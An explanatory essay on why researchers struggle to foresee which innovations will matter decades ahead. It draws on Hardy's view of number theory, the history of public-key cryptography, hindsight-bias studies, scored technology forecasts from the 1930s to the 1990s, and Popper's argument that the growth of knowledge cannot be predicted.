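# Why Researchers Find It Hard to Foresee Which Innovations Will Matter Decades Ahead

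## What does it mean to foresee that an innovation will matter?

An innovation is a new idea, method or device that others can use or build on. Its importance is how much later work or practice comes to depend on it. Research funders, companies and governments bet on importance when they choose which projects to fund, and scientists do the same when they choose a problem to work on for ten years. Philosophers, historians, economists and psychologists have asked how good these bets are. The answer depends heavily on the forecast horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about.

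Many scientists think the bets are poor even over short horizons. The chemist John Meurig Thomas, in *Foresight, Unpredictability & Chance in Chemistry & Cognate Subjects* (2014), recalled hearing the Nobel laureate John Kendrew remark that even experts cannot usually predict what will happen in their own fields more than three years ahead. The remark surprised Thomas, who came round to it as he learned more about his own and neighbouring subjects. This is the opinion of two very well-informed people, with historical examples behind it, and neither of them kept score. "Predict what will happen" also covers several different feats:

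- Conceiving an idea before it exists. Whoever manages this has already made a good part of the innovation.
- Recognising the importance of an idea that exists. The idea is there to inspect, and the forecaster has to judge whether later work or practice will depend on it.
- Dating an advance. Someone may be right that a thing will come and wrong by forty years about when.
- Predicting a trend without knowing its causes. An engineer can expect the cost of a machine to go on falling at its past rate without any notion of which improvements will bring it down. Forecasters call this trend extrapolation.

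One famous case touches all four.

### Hardy and the theory of numbers

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the leading English mathematician G. H. Hardy defended mathematics as an art. He considered knowledge useful if it was likely to add to people's material comfort "now or in the comparatively near future". By that definition, he wrote, "the great bulk of higher mathematics is useless". He included his main field, number theory (the study of whole numbers, especially primes), along with relativity and quantum mechanics. Writing in wartime, he added that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years".

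Number theory now protects a large share of the world's private communication. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key by some safe route, such as a courier. Diffie and Hellman, in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), saw that this would not work on large computer networks. Among $n$ users there are $(n^2-n)/2$ pairs who might want to talk privately, or about 500 billion pairs for a million users. They proposed public-key cryptography, which splits the key in two. Each user publishes an enciphering key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a deciphering key that nobody can feasibly work out from the published one. Diffie and Hellman did not have a practical system of this kind.

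Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978), supplied one, which cryptographers call RSA after their initials. A user picks two secret primes $p$ and $q$ of about 100 digits each and publishes their product $n$ together with a number $e$. The sender turns the message into a number $M$, raises it to the power $e$, and transmits the remainder on division by $n$. The receiver raises that remainder to a secret power $d$ and again keeps the remainder on division by $n$. The user has chosen $d$ and $e$ so that $ed = k(p-1)(q-1)+1$ for some whole number $k$. An identity of Fermat and Euler does the rest. If $M$ shares no factor with $n$, then

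$$M^{(p-1)(q-1)} \equiv 1 \pmod n, \quad\text{so}\quad M^{ed} \equiv M \pmod n,$$

and the original message comes back. (Rivest and colleagues cover the remaining values of $M$ separately.) With toy primes 3 and 11, $n$ is 33, and $e=3$, $d=7$ will do. The message 4 becomes 64, which leaves remainder 31, and $31^7$ leaves remainder 4. An eavesdropper who could recover $p$ and $q$ from $n$ could compute $d$, so the security of the scheme rests on the difficulty of factoring.

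Hardy knew this mathematics well, but he had no way to run it and no reason to. Rivest and colleagues estimated that a high-speed computer would need a few seconds to encrypt a 200-digit message, far less time than any machine of 1940 would have needed. Their motive was "electronic mail". Diffie and Hellman started from cheap digital hardware, cash dispensers, computer terminals and networks that would connect strangers. They also drew on the study of how much computation problems require, which they described as a recent discipline.

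Neither Hardy nor anyone else had conceived of public-key cryptography in 1940, although one ingredient was decades old. In the 1870s, a century before public-key cryptography was invented, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that some operations are easy to do and hard to undo. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, *An Early Idea on Factoring*, he mentioned both encryption and factoring. He also challenged readers to factor 8,616,460,799 and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know the answer, but MathWorld's *Jevons' Number* lists a factorisation published in 1903.

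Hardy did fail to recognise the importance of work he already knew. He thought number theory had almost no practical value, though he hedged this judgement more than his reputation suggests. He wrote that "time may change all this" and pointed out that no one had foreseen the uses of matrices and groups in modern physics. In his notes to *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (2019), Alan Cain collects twenty passages about Hardy, most of which describe him as taking pride in uselessness, advocating it or hoping it would last. Cain shows that he did none of these things. On Cain's reading, Hardy was wrong only about how probable practical uses were and how soon they would come.

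Even the claim that Hardy got the timing wrong is hard to prove for number theory, because "many years" is not a specific period. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote a classified paper describing what was essentially RSA. His unit's main job, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, was to provide secure codes for government and the armed forces. If that was the first warlike use of number theory, it came thirty-three years after Hardy's 1940 prediction, which a generous reader would count as "many years". His prediction held up less well for relativity if the atomic bomb counts as an application of it, since the bomb came only five years later.

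Hardy's own paragraph contained enough evidence for a decent forecast of the trend. Matrices and groups had once looked useless and were later put to use, so some of the mathematics still without uses would probably become useful too. Making that forecast didn't require identifying which parts. Hardy instead relied on "the evidence so far", which he thought favoured the dull parts of the subject. Cain also noticed that Hardy dropped the word "future" when quoting the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead on the "tremendous future effect" of mathematical knowledge. Hardy's reply deals only with effects that mathematics had already had.

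The people who conceived the idea were not necessarily better at recognising its importance. Cocks was building on the work of his colleague James Ellis, who wrote two papers on "non-secret encryption" in 1970, according to The Aperiodical. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a method closely related to Diffie and Hellman's in 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), argues that the agency had the mathematics but never understood its significance. He reasons that armies distribute keys down the chain of command and soldiers do not need to exchange secrets with strangers, so the agency never faced the problem that drove Diffie and Hellman. This is plausible, but Schneier is inferring what people thought inside a secretive organisation.

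Open publication did not guarantee recognition either. A reviewer of Diffie and Hellman's paper "was unconvinced" by its techniques, according to the review reproduced on the web page *Some Quotes*. The doubt was more reasonable than it now looks, since Diffie and Hellman themselves called the problem of building a public-key system "still largely open".

### Measures of importance

How wrong Hardy was depends partly on how we measure whether work mattered. The most common measure is citations, the number of later publications that list a work among their references. Citations are easy to collect, but authors stop citing what everybody knows. Rivest and colleagues needed the identity of Fermat and Euler to prove that their method works, but they supported it with a single general reference that they also used for several other standard facts, so Fermat and Euler would get no citations from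 their paper. Citations can also come very late, as with the papers that bibliometricians call sleeping beauties.

Adoption is the number of users, or of systems in use. Public-key cryptography is very widely adopted by this measure. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes it and digital signatures as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. For twenty-four years, Cocks's version of the same mathematics had no citations in the open literature and no users outside classified work.

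An innovation can also matter because it reduces costs. Diffie and Hellman named the expense and delay of distributing encryption keys as a major barrier to moving business onto networks, so one could value their idea by the couriers it made unnecessary. A method can spread everywhere yet save each user very little, or it can save a few firms a fortune.

Another test of whether an innovation matters is whether a later system could work without it. RSA, for example, could not work without the Fermat–Euler identity. But an innovation that is essential to one design is still replaceable if engineers could have achieved the same end with a different design.

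Hardy's own career shows how widely the measures can differ. In 1908 he sent the journal *Science* a short letter on heredity, making what he called a "very simple point" that geneticists now know as the Hardy–Weinberg law. Cain quotes the geneticist James Crow, who called the letter mathematically Hardy's most trivial paper and by far his most widely known. Hardy judged mathematics by its depth and beauty, and the letter would rank near the bottom by those standards.

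### Hindsight bias

Everyone who reads Hardy today knows about the internet, and it is very hard to set that knowledge aside. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome, once it is known, as more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described his classic 1975 experiments on this bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003).

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups also read a final sentence that reported a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of the four reports were false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. The Before group gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2%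 among students told that the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, the Before group's estimate was 21.3%, compared with 38.4% among students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won. Across six versions of the experiment, students told an outcome rated it more probable than the Before group did in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students also changed their minds about which facts had mattered. Those who heard of a British victory gave much more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses. Similarly, the remark about factoring stands out to a modern reader of Jevons.

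Some of this shift could be reasonable because, as Fischhoff pointed out, someone who learns how one war ended has learned something about wars of that kind. His next two experiments addressed this. In one, students who had been told an outcome were asked to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated the reported outcome higher in 13 of 16 cases, by 9.2 points on average. In the other, students who had been told the outcome guessed the answers of fellow students who hadn't, and rated it higher in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average. What they had learned about wars doesn't justify these errors, because they were estimating what someone who didn't know the outcome would say.

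People's memories of their own predictions are biased in the same direction. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of various possible events. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. They also remembered hardly any surprises, although they had been surprised quite often.

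FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025, who also studied depressive symptoms, reported failures. The direction of the bias looks believable, but one could not correct a historian's judgement simply by subtracting ten points. Fischhoff's subjects judged wars, a near-riot and therapy patients, so applying the result to inventions requires a further inference.

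### Remembered cases and fair tests

Even an unbiased reader would be misled by the stories that have survived. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians drag "into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and push those that lost into the background. Similarly, people retell the stories of neglected ideas that later succeeded, but not of those that deserved their neglect.

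Suppose that experts in 1940 dismissed a thousand mathematical results as useless, and ten of those results later turned out to have important uses. The experts would have been right 99% of the time, but nearly all the anecdotes passed down would be about the ten. A reader who knew only those anecdotes would conclude that experts are always wrong about such things. Hardy's remark on number theory is one such anecdote. It shows that a first-rate specialist can miss the future importance of his own field, but not how often this happens.

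To measure how often people foresee that an innovation will matter, we need forecasts that were written down and dated before the outcome, so that nobody has to rely on memory. The outcome must also be defined precisely enough that two people checking it later would agree. Hardy's "warlike purpose" is too vague. Cocks wrote his paper in 1973, but Schneier reports that the first military device to use public-key cryptography came only in the 1980s. A forecast of a military use by 1975 would be right if the paper counts, but wrong if a device is required. The outcome must also be observable, and no outsider could have known to count Cocks's paper until 1997.

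The last requirement is a comparison rule. If Hardy had given number theory a 5% chance of military use within thirty years, nobody could tell from that one case whether 5% was a good estimate. Fischhoff makes the same point about a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%. Since the war did not happen, the only estimate anyone can prove wrong is 100%. If Hardy had given probabilities for many fields, one could compare them with a rule that needs no insight, such as giving every field the same chance, equal to the share of apparently useless fields that had found a use in the previous thirty years. Hardy would have shown foresight if his probabilities were more accurate than the rule's. Kendrew's three-year limit provides a horizon, but no defined outcome or comparison rule.

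This kind of test suits recognition, dating and trends, but not conceiving, because the question itself contains the idea. Asking a forecaster in 1940 whether armies would ever use ciphers with published keys would have given them the idea. Evidence that somebody conceived an idea has to come from dated documents, like Ellis's papers of 1970, in which they wrote it down unprompted.

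## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

In June 1937 a US government committee published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, an early official attempt to predict which inventions would change the country. The sociologist William Fielding Ogburn directed the work, and President Roosevelt took the 450,000-word report on a weekend cruise, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. The committee hoped to foresee the next important inventions because, as the newspaper article *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions* explained, the United States might have looked very different if its government had foreseen at the turn of the century how the telephone, the car, the aeroplane, the cinema, rayon and radio would develop.

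Ogburn's committee mostly picked inventions that already existed and seemed ready to spread. Its list included mechanical cotton pickers, air conditioning, plastics, television, synthetic rubber and facsimile transmission, most of which became important. It also included growing crops in trays, which mattered much less.

Critics of the report usually point out that it missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet propulsion and the electronic computer, all of which worked within ten years. The committee would have had to conceive of nuclear fission itself, because nobody discovered it until December 1938. But Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, and Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine soon afterwards, so the committee could have included both by recognising the importance of work already in print.

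Later forecasters attached dates to their predictions, which makes it easier to keep score.

### The Delphi panels of 1964

When experts meet to agree on a forecast, the loudest person may dominate, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have just defended publicly. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank, designed the Delphi method to avoid these problems. According to *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016), its two essential features are anonymity and feedback. The experts never learn who else is taking part, and between rounds of questions the organisers show them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons.

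Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the method to look up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. The science panel went through four rounds, about two months apart:

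1. Members listed inventions and breakthroughs that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the answers into 49 items.
2. For each item, members gave the probability that it would arrive in each of several periods. From these answers Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member thought the item had a 50% chance of having arrived. They then found the median of those years and the range covering the middle half of the panel.
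3. Members learned where the panel broadly agreed, and could object. On 17 disputed items, those with unusually early or late dates had to give reasons.
4. Members saw the majority view on the remaining items alongside the minority's reasons, and answered again.

One item was the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities. The panel's median date for this was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. By the fourth round, members had read the minority's argument that the research had barely begun and that public hostility would cause delays. The middle half of the answers spanned 66 years at first and only 20 at the end. Some of these shifts occurred because the organisers reworded the question and the panel's membership changed.

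Across all the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the middle range of answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. This shows growing agreement, but not necessarily accuracy. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reported that accuracy also rises from round to round, but the experiments used facts that he could readily verify, so the result may not hold for inventions thirty years away. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) concluded that the conventional version of the Delphi method was unreliable and had no scientific validation.

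The panels were at least cautious about dates. On average, the middle range of their dates spanned about as many years as remained until the expected event. For an event expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, the range would typically run from 1988 to 2024.

Gordon later listed thirteen forecasts that were on target, including desalination of sea water, organ transplants, artificial organs, oral contraceptives, automated translation and central data banks. His five "big misses" include fusion power, limited weather control, a crewed landing on Mars, and a world population below 6 billion in 2000. The panel's median population forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion, about a billion too low. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) notes that the panel expected the population to reach 8 billion only by 2100, but it was already 7.8 billion in 2020.

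Thirteen hits and five misses should not be read as a 72% success rate. Gordon called his review cursory, and he was assessing his own work. Oral contraceptives had been on sale in the United States since 1960, so that forecast was only about how effective, cheap and common they would become. He also ignored whether forecasts came true on time. The panels' combined picture of 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and automatic translating machines that improved communication around the world. Machine translation came into everyday use decades later.

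### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely to arrive by the end of the century. The list has become the standard test case for long-range technology forecasts because someone outside the project later scored its accuracy using a stated rule.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to independently rate a hundred forecasts from *The Year 2000*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the scale, which ran from 1 for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, through 2 for a good one that had come true and 3 for "not yet", down to 5 for "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed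 if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the hundred passed.

The best-rated forecasts were of cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation. The other two were about mining and excavating with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

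Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90–95 per cent" of the estimates behind the list. This statement is ambiguous, and elsewhere in the book they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser resolves this ambiguity using the 25 "less likely" innovations they list right after the hundred. They offer even-money odds on these, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If these 25 were less likely than the hundred, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83%. On this reading, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45.

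Albright also grouped the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were right in computers and communication, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. His explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, a trend anyone could see and extend.

A less flattering explanation is that Kahn and Wiener were optimistic about nearly everything. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same list, observed that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. A forecaster who predicts that every proposed invention will succeed will score well in whichever field advances fastest, without any special knowledge of it. To show insight, Kahn and Wiener would have had to be more cautious about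 hibernation than about computers, but they listed both as very likely.

### Whether and when

The Tauri Group, a defence contractor, assembled a much larger collection of old technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense and checked them against later events. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports 310 verified forecasts in an early round and 1,055 in a later one. The main published analysis, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and the kind of technology. Only the method and the forecast horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

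Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted year. If someone in 1980 predicted a device for 1990, it had to appear between 1987 and 1993. A twenty-year forecast got a window of twelve years. Even with this wider window for longer forecasts, success rates fell from 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years to 14% for eleven years or more, according to Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Fye and colleagues seem to have dropped horizons beyond twenty years as outliers.

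Fye and colleagues also found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend line, did best overall and were better at predicting when events would happen. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, so adding a few years to each would not have corrected the forecasts. Methods were not assigned to questions at random, and trend lines may have done better partly because people use them for things that are already measured and have been changing fairly smoothly.

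A forecaster can be right about an invention and still get nothing from it. Gwern Branwen argues this in his essay *Timing Technology*, which draws on Stewart Brand's 1987 book about the MIT Media Lab. The lab's researchers were good at seeing what people would one day want from computers. Much of what they demonstrated became ordinary, but usually much later and in products made by others. In the late 1970s, for example, MIT researchers from the same circle filmed the streets of Aspen, Colorado, to make the Aspen Movie Map, a videodisc that let viewers "drive" around town on a screen. Google launched Street View in 2007. A prediction in 1980 that the public would be doing this by 1990 would have failed the 30% rule by fourteen years, though the same prediction would look impressive if it had given no date.

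Branwen argues that this is the usual pattern. People can often tell that a technology is possible and desirable, but not which year someone will overcome the remaining obstacles, and a company founded too early goes bankrupt even though its founders were right. The Media Lab is a favourable case, since its staff were unusually talented and Brand chose what to show. It shows that good ideas can be decades early, but not how many of the ideas people were confident about at the time never materialised.

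Kott and Perconti's own study shows how much the date matters to the score. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, gathered 81 forecasts that five authors or groups had made in the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020 (or in a few cases 2025). One source was a military adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts, at least four rating each one, on a scale from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average was 0.76, more than five times the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons.

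Most of this gap probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, a tested system existed, a company offered it for sale, or any country used it, even experimentally. It could have arrived many years earlier. For a forecast made in 1996 for 2020, the 30% rule would require the weapon to appear between about 2013 and 2027. A weapon that appeared in 2005 would fail under that rule but count as a complete success for Kott and Perconti. They also gave partial credit, and some of the forecasts they scored were easy. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and the V-22 Osprey, a military transport with tilting rotors, had first flown in 1989.

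| Study | Horizon | When a forecast counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon around the stated year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | About 20–30 years | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

Despite the change of rules, forecasts about information technology still scored higher than forecasts about physical technologies. Kott and Perconti found an average of 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, command systems and cyber and electronic warfare, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Some of their forecasts about physical technologies contradict each other. One predicts that laser weapons will shoot down aircraft from the air, while another says that no ground or air platform will have laser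 weapons. A second pair disagrees about electromagnetic guns. One forecast in each pair was almost certain to be wrong, but if we assume the other was right and leave out both pairs, the average for physical technologies rises only to about 0.67. Albright found the same advantage for information technology in forecasts from the 1960s, as did Fye and colleagues for computers and robots. All three results may partly reflect the unusually fast progress of computing throughout this period.

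### Why the scorers disagree

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know whether long-range forecasts, including those about AI, deserved any attention, and he chose these science fiction writers because they were famous for entertaining people rather than for having been right. Arb searched 475 files of their essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. It marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

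Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports that, among unambiguous predictions looking at least thirty years ahead, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. For predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5, the figures were 48%, 58% and 6%. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. He also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

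Karnofsky concluded that the futurists' track record "seems ... fine". Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, wrote that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The figures are less certain than they look. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. When Karnofsky kept only difficult predictions about technology with definite dates, Asimov had five right, one wrong and four ambiguous. His success rate was 83% if the ambiguous cases are excluded, or 50% if they are counted as wrong.

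The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that they all had poor records. He put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others were too vague to score.

Scorers can differ widely about the same forecaster. According to Luu, Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86%, and a supporter defended this figure by citing a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. Luu scored that list and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two further assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. True and false predictions were roughly equal in number for 2009, but false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one for 2019. These two results fit the usual decline in accuracy over longer horizons, but the gap between 86% and 7% must come largely from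 what each scorer was willing to accept as true. Scoring one's own predictions also helps raise scores. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored themselves at about 67%, and that he found Albright's results sobering when he reread them.

The scorers also chose different people. Luu's futurists had become famous for bold claims, so his sample leans towards bold forecasts. To find methods that worked, he added some better forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100% by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. Such predictions can be accurate without helping anyone find the next important innovation.

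Arb's difficulty ratings were meant to deal with this problem, but people assigned them decades later, knowing what had happened. Hindsight bias should make successful predictions look easier than they were, and so move them out of the "difficult" group. It may have affected the rating of Clarke's 1964 prediction that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb's scorers lowered its difficulty to 3, but Karnofsky thought it deserved a higher rating.

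Karnofsky and Luu wanted different things from a forecaster. Karnofsky would be satisfied if thoughtful people's surprising predictions came true about half the time, because a 50% chance of something enormous is worth preparing for. Luu wanted reliable methods, and he objected to how futurists reason. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would soon rise by more than a year annually. By Luu's figures, it was rising by 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. These objections are compatible with Karnofsky's view that Asimov did respectably.

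Neither man had a baseline. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of forecasts ten or more years ahead that would settle such arguments, and concluded that we can learn little from the existing ones. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and nobody had asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time, so we can't tell whether 45% is impressive. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since they usually had no plan for checking the results. Muehlhauser also wasn't convinced by the "random guess" that Fye and colleagues used for comparison. He paid members of that team to do a new study of long-range forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from too.

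Muehlhauser's complaint about vagueness applies especially to forecasts of innovations. He lists some old forecasts that are precise enough to judge, but most of them are about quantities, such as a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000 or a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 parts per million. Many of his vague examples are about new technologies. The 1964 panels predicted "reliable" weather forecasts, "general immunization" and "high-IQ machines", and people could argue indefinitely about whether any of these has arrived. So the clearest evidence we have is about forecasting trends, and we can't learn much from it about who can spot an important invention.

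The best-designed work, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, avoided most of these faults. His experts chose from fixed answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so he could compare their accuracy with random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. But the questions were about politics and economics, and the long-term results he published in 2005 mostly covered three to five years.

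### The innovations that nobody listed

All these studies take the predictions that forecasters wrote down and check whether each one came true. They leave out innovations that no forecaster mentioned, so missing an important one does not lower the measured accuracy.

Suppose that in 1990 a forecaster names ten innovations that she expects to change laboratory work by 2020. Seven of them arrive, along with three that she never thought of. We measure each innovation's importance by counting how many of the world's thousand leading laboratories could not do their main work in 2020 without it. All the numbers here are invented.

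| Innovations | In her forecast? | Arrived by 2020? | Laboratories that depend on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F, G | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| H, I, J | Yes | No | 0 |
| K | No | Yes | 900 |
| L | No | Yes | 800 |
| M | No | Yes | 700 |

The forecaster scores 70%, which would put her well ahead of Kahn and Wiener, but she missed the three innovations that mattered most. Measuring the share of new arrivals she foresaw doesn't reveal this failure, because she foresaw seven out of ten. It shows up only when we weight each innovation by its importance. Her seven successes account for 140 of the 2,540 cases of dependence, or about 5.5%.

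Gordon and Helmer wrote that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". They still tried to elicit some by asking the science panel what the world urgently needed, on the theory that need drives invention. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that forecasters missed, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their work and one common to the whole literature. They add that for an army, failing to foresee a weapon is as serious as expecting one that never comes.

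The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) treats accuracy as desirable but not strictly necessary for a forecast to succeed. This is reasonable if the purpose is to help people prepare, but it makes omissions more serious. A mistaken forecast of weather control may lead a government to waste some money, but a government can't prepare at all for a technology that nobody forecast.

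Researchers could roughly score the omissions in old forecasts. People who had never seen the forecasts would list the most important innovations of the past thirty years, using a measure of importance chosen beforehand. A separate group would then search the forecasts for each one. Critics of Ogburn's report have done something like this informally, but they started with innovations the committee had missed and didn't count how many important ones it had predicted.

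Matching forecasts to outcomes would be difficult. For example, the 1964 panel expected that a "central data storage facility with wide access" for retrieving information would appear between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that, because what became the internet grew steadily, this forecast might count as true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Anyone doing the matching would also have to decide whether the panel had foreseen the internet or only a very large library.

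## Is it logically possible to predict an idea before anyone has had it?

The forecasters of 1937 and 1964 left out many innovations that later became important. Some of these omissions were oversights. Penicillin, for example, was already in a journal that the forecasters could have read. But the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that no amount of talent or effort could have prevented others, because a forecaster who described the missing idea would already have had it.

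### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Popper made his argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), an attack on the belief that history follows laws from which scientists can foretell its course. He had Marxism particularly in mind. In the preface he admitted that his earlier arguments had shown only that historicism was "a poor method", and he then offered a refutation. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes its five steps, which amount to this:

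1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicists have misconceived their aim, and historicism collapses.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found it convincing in itself that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a physicist in 1957 has good grounds for predicting that the textbooks of 1987 will contain a certain law, and she expects those textbooks to be right, then she has good grounds for believing the law now. The law therefore already belongs to the knowledge of 1957.

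Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. A professor could similarly tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know answers they don't know, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. The article grants that people will very probably keep making discoveries nobody anticipated, as they always have, but this conclusion comes from experience, whereas Popper had promised a logical one.

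Popper's claim also conflates predicting an answer with predicting that someone will find it. A patient who gives blood on Monday may know that she will learn her blood group by Thursday without knowing what it is. She has predicted that her knowledge will grow without yet having the new knowledge.

Even if nobody could predict any discovery, some of history might still be predictable, as Popper accepted. He wrote that he had refuted prediction only insofar as new knowledge influences events, and that economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") and unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because they combine conditional predictions with facts about the solar system,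 which is isolated and repeats itself. Research is neither isolated nor repetitive, but it allows conditional predictions. For example, if a laboratory runs a well-designed trial of a drug, it will probably find out whether the drug works.

### Predictors that predict themselves

Popper knew that his short argument was not a proof. He said he had a proof, and he eventually published it in *The Open Universe* (1982). There he concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

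If someone asks a computer at noon to print a complete description of its state at one o'clock, the computer has to start from its state at noon and work through everything it will do in the next hour. But it will spend that hour making this prediction, so each step of the calculation is one more thing to calculate, and it can't finish before one o'clock. Popper extended the result to groups of predictors and concluded that "no society can predict, scientifically, its own future states of knowledge".

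A faster machine could get round the time limit by running a copy of the slower one and printing the result at half past twelve. But if the result is a new mathematical proof, the faster machine now has the proof, so it has made the discovery early, not just predicted it. The science journalist John Horgan reports in *The Popper Paradox* that Popper once told him that, if determinism were true, someone who knew enough physics and chemistry could "predict what Mozart will write tomorrow". Anyone who predicted the music in full detail would already have the score.

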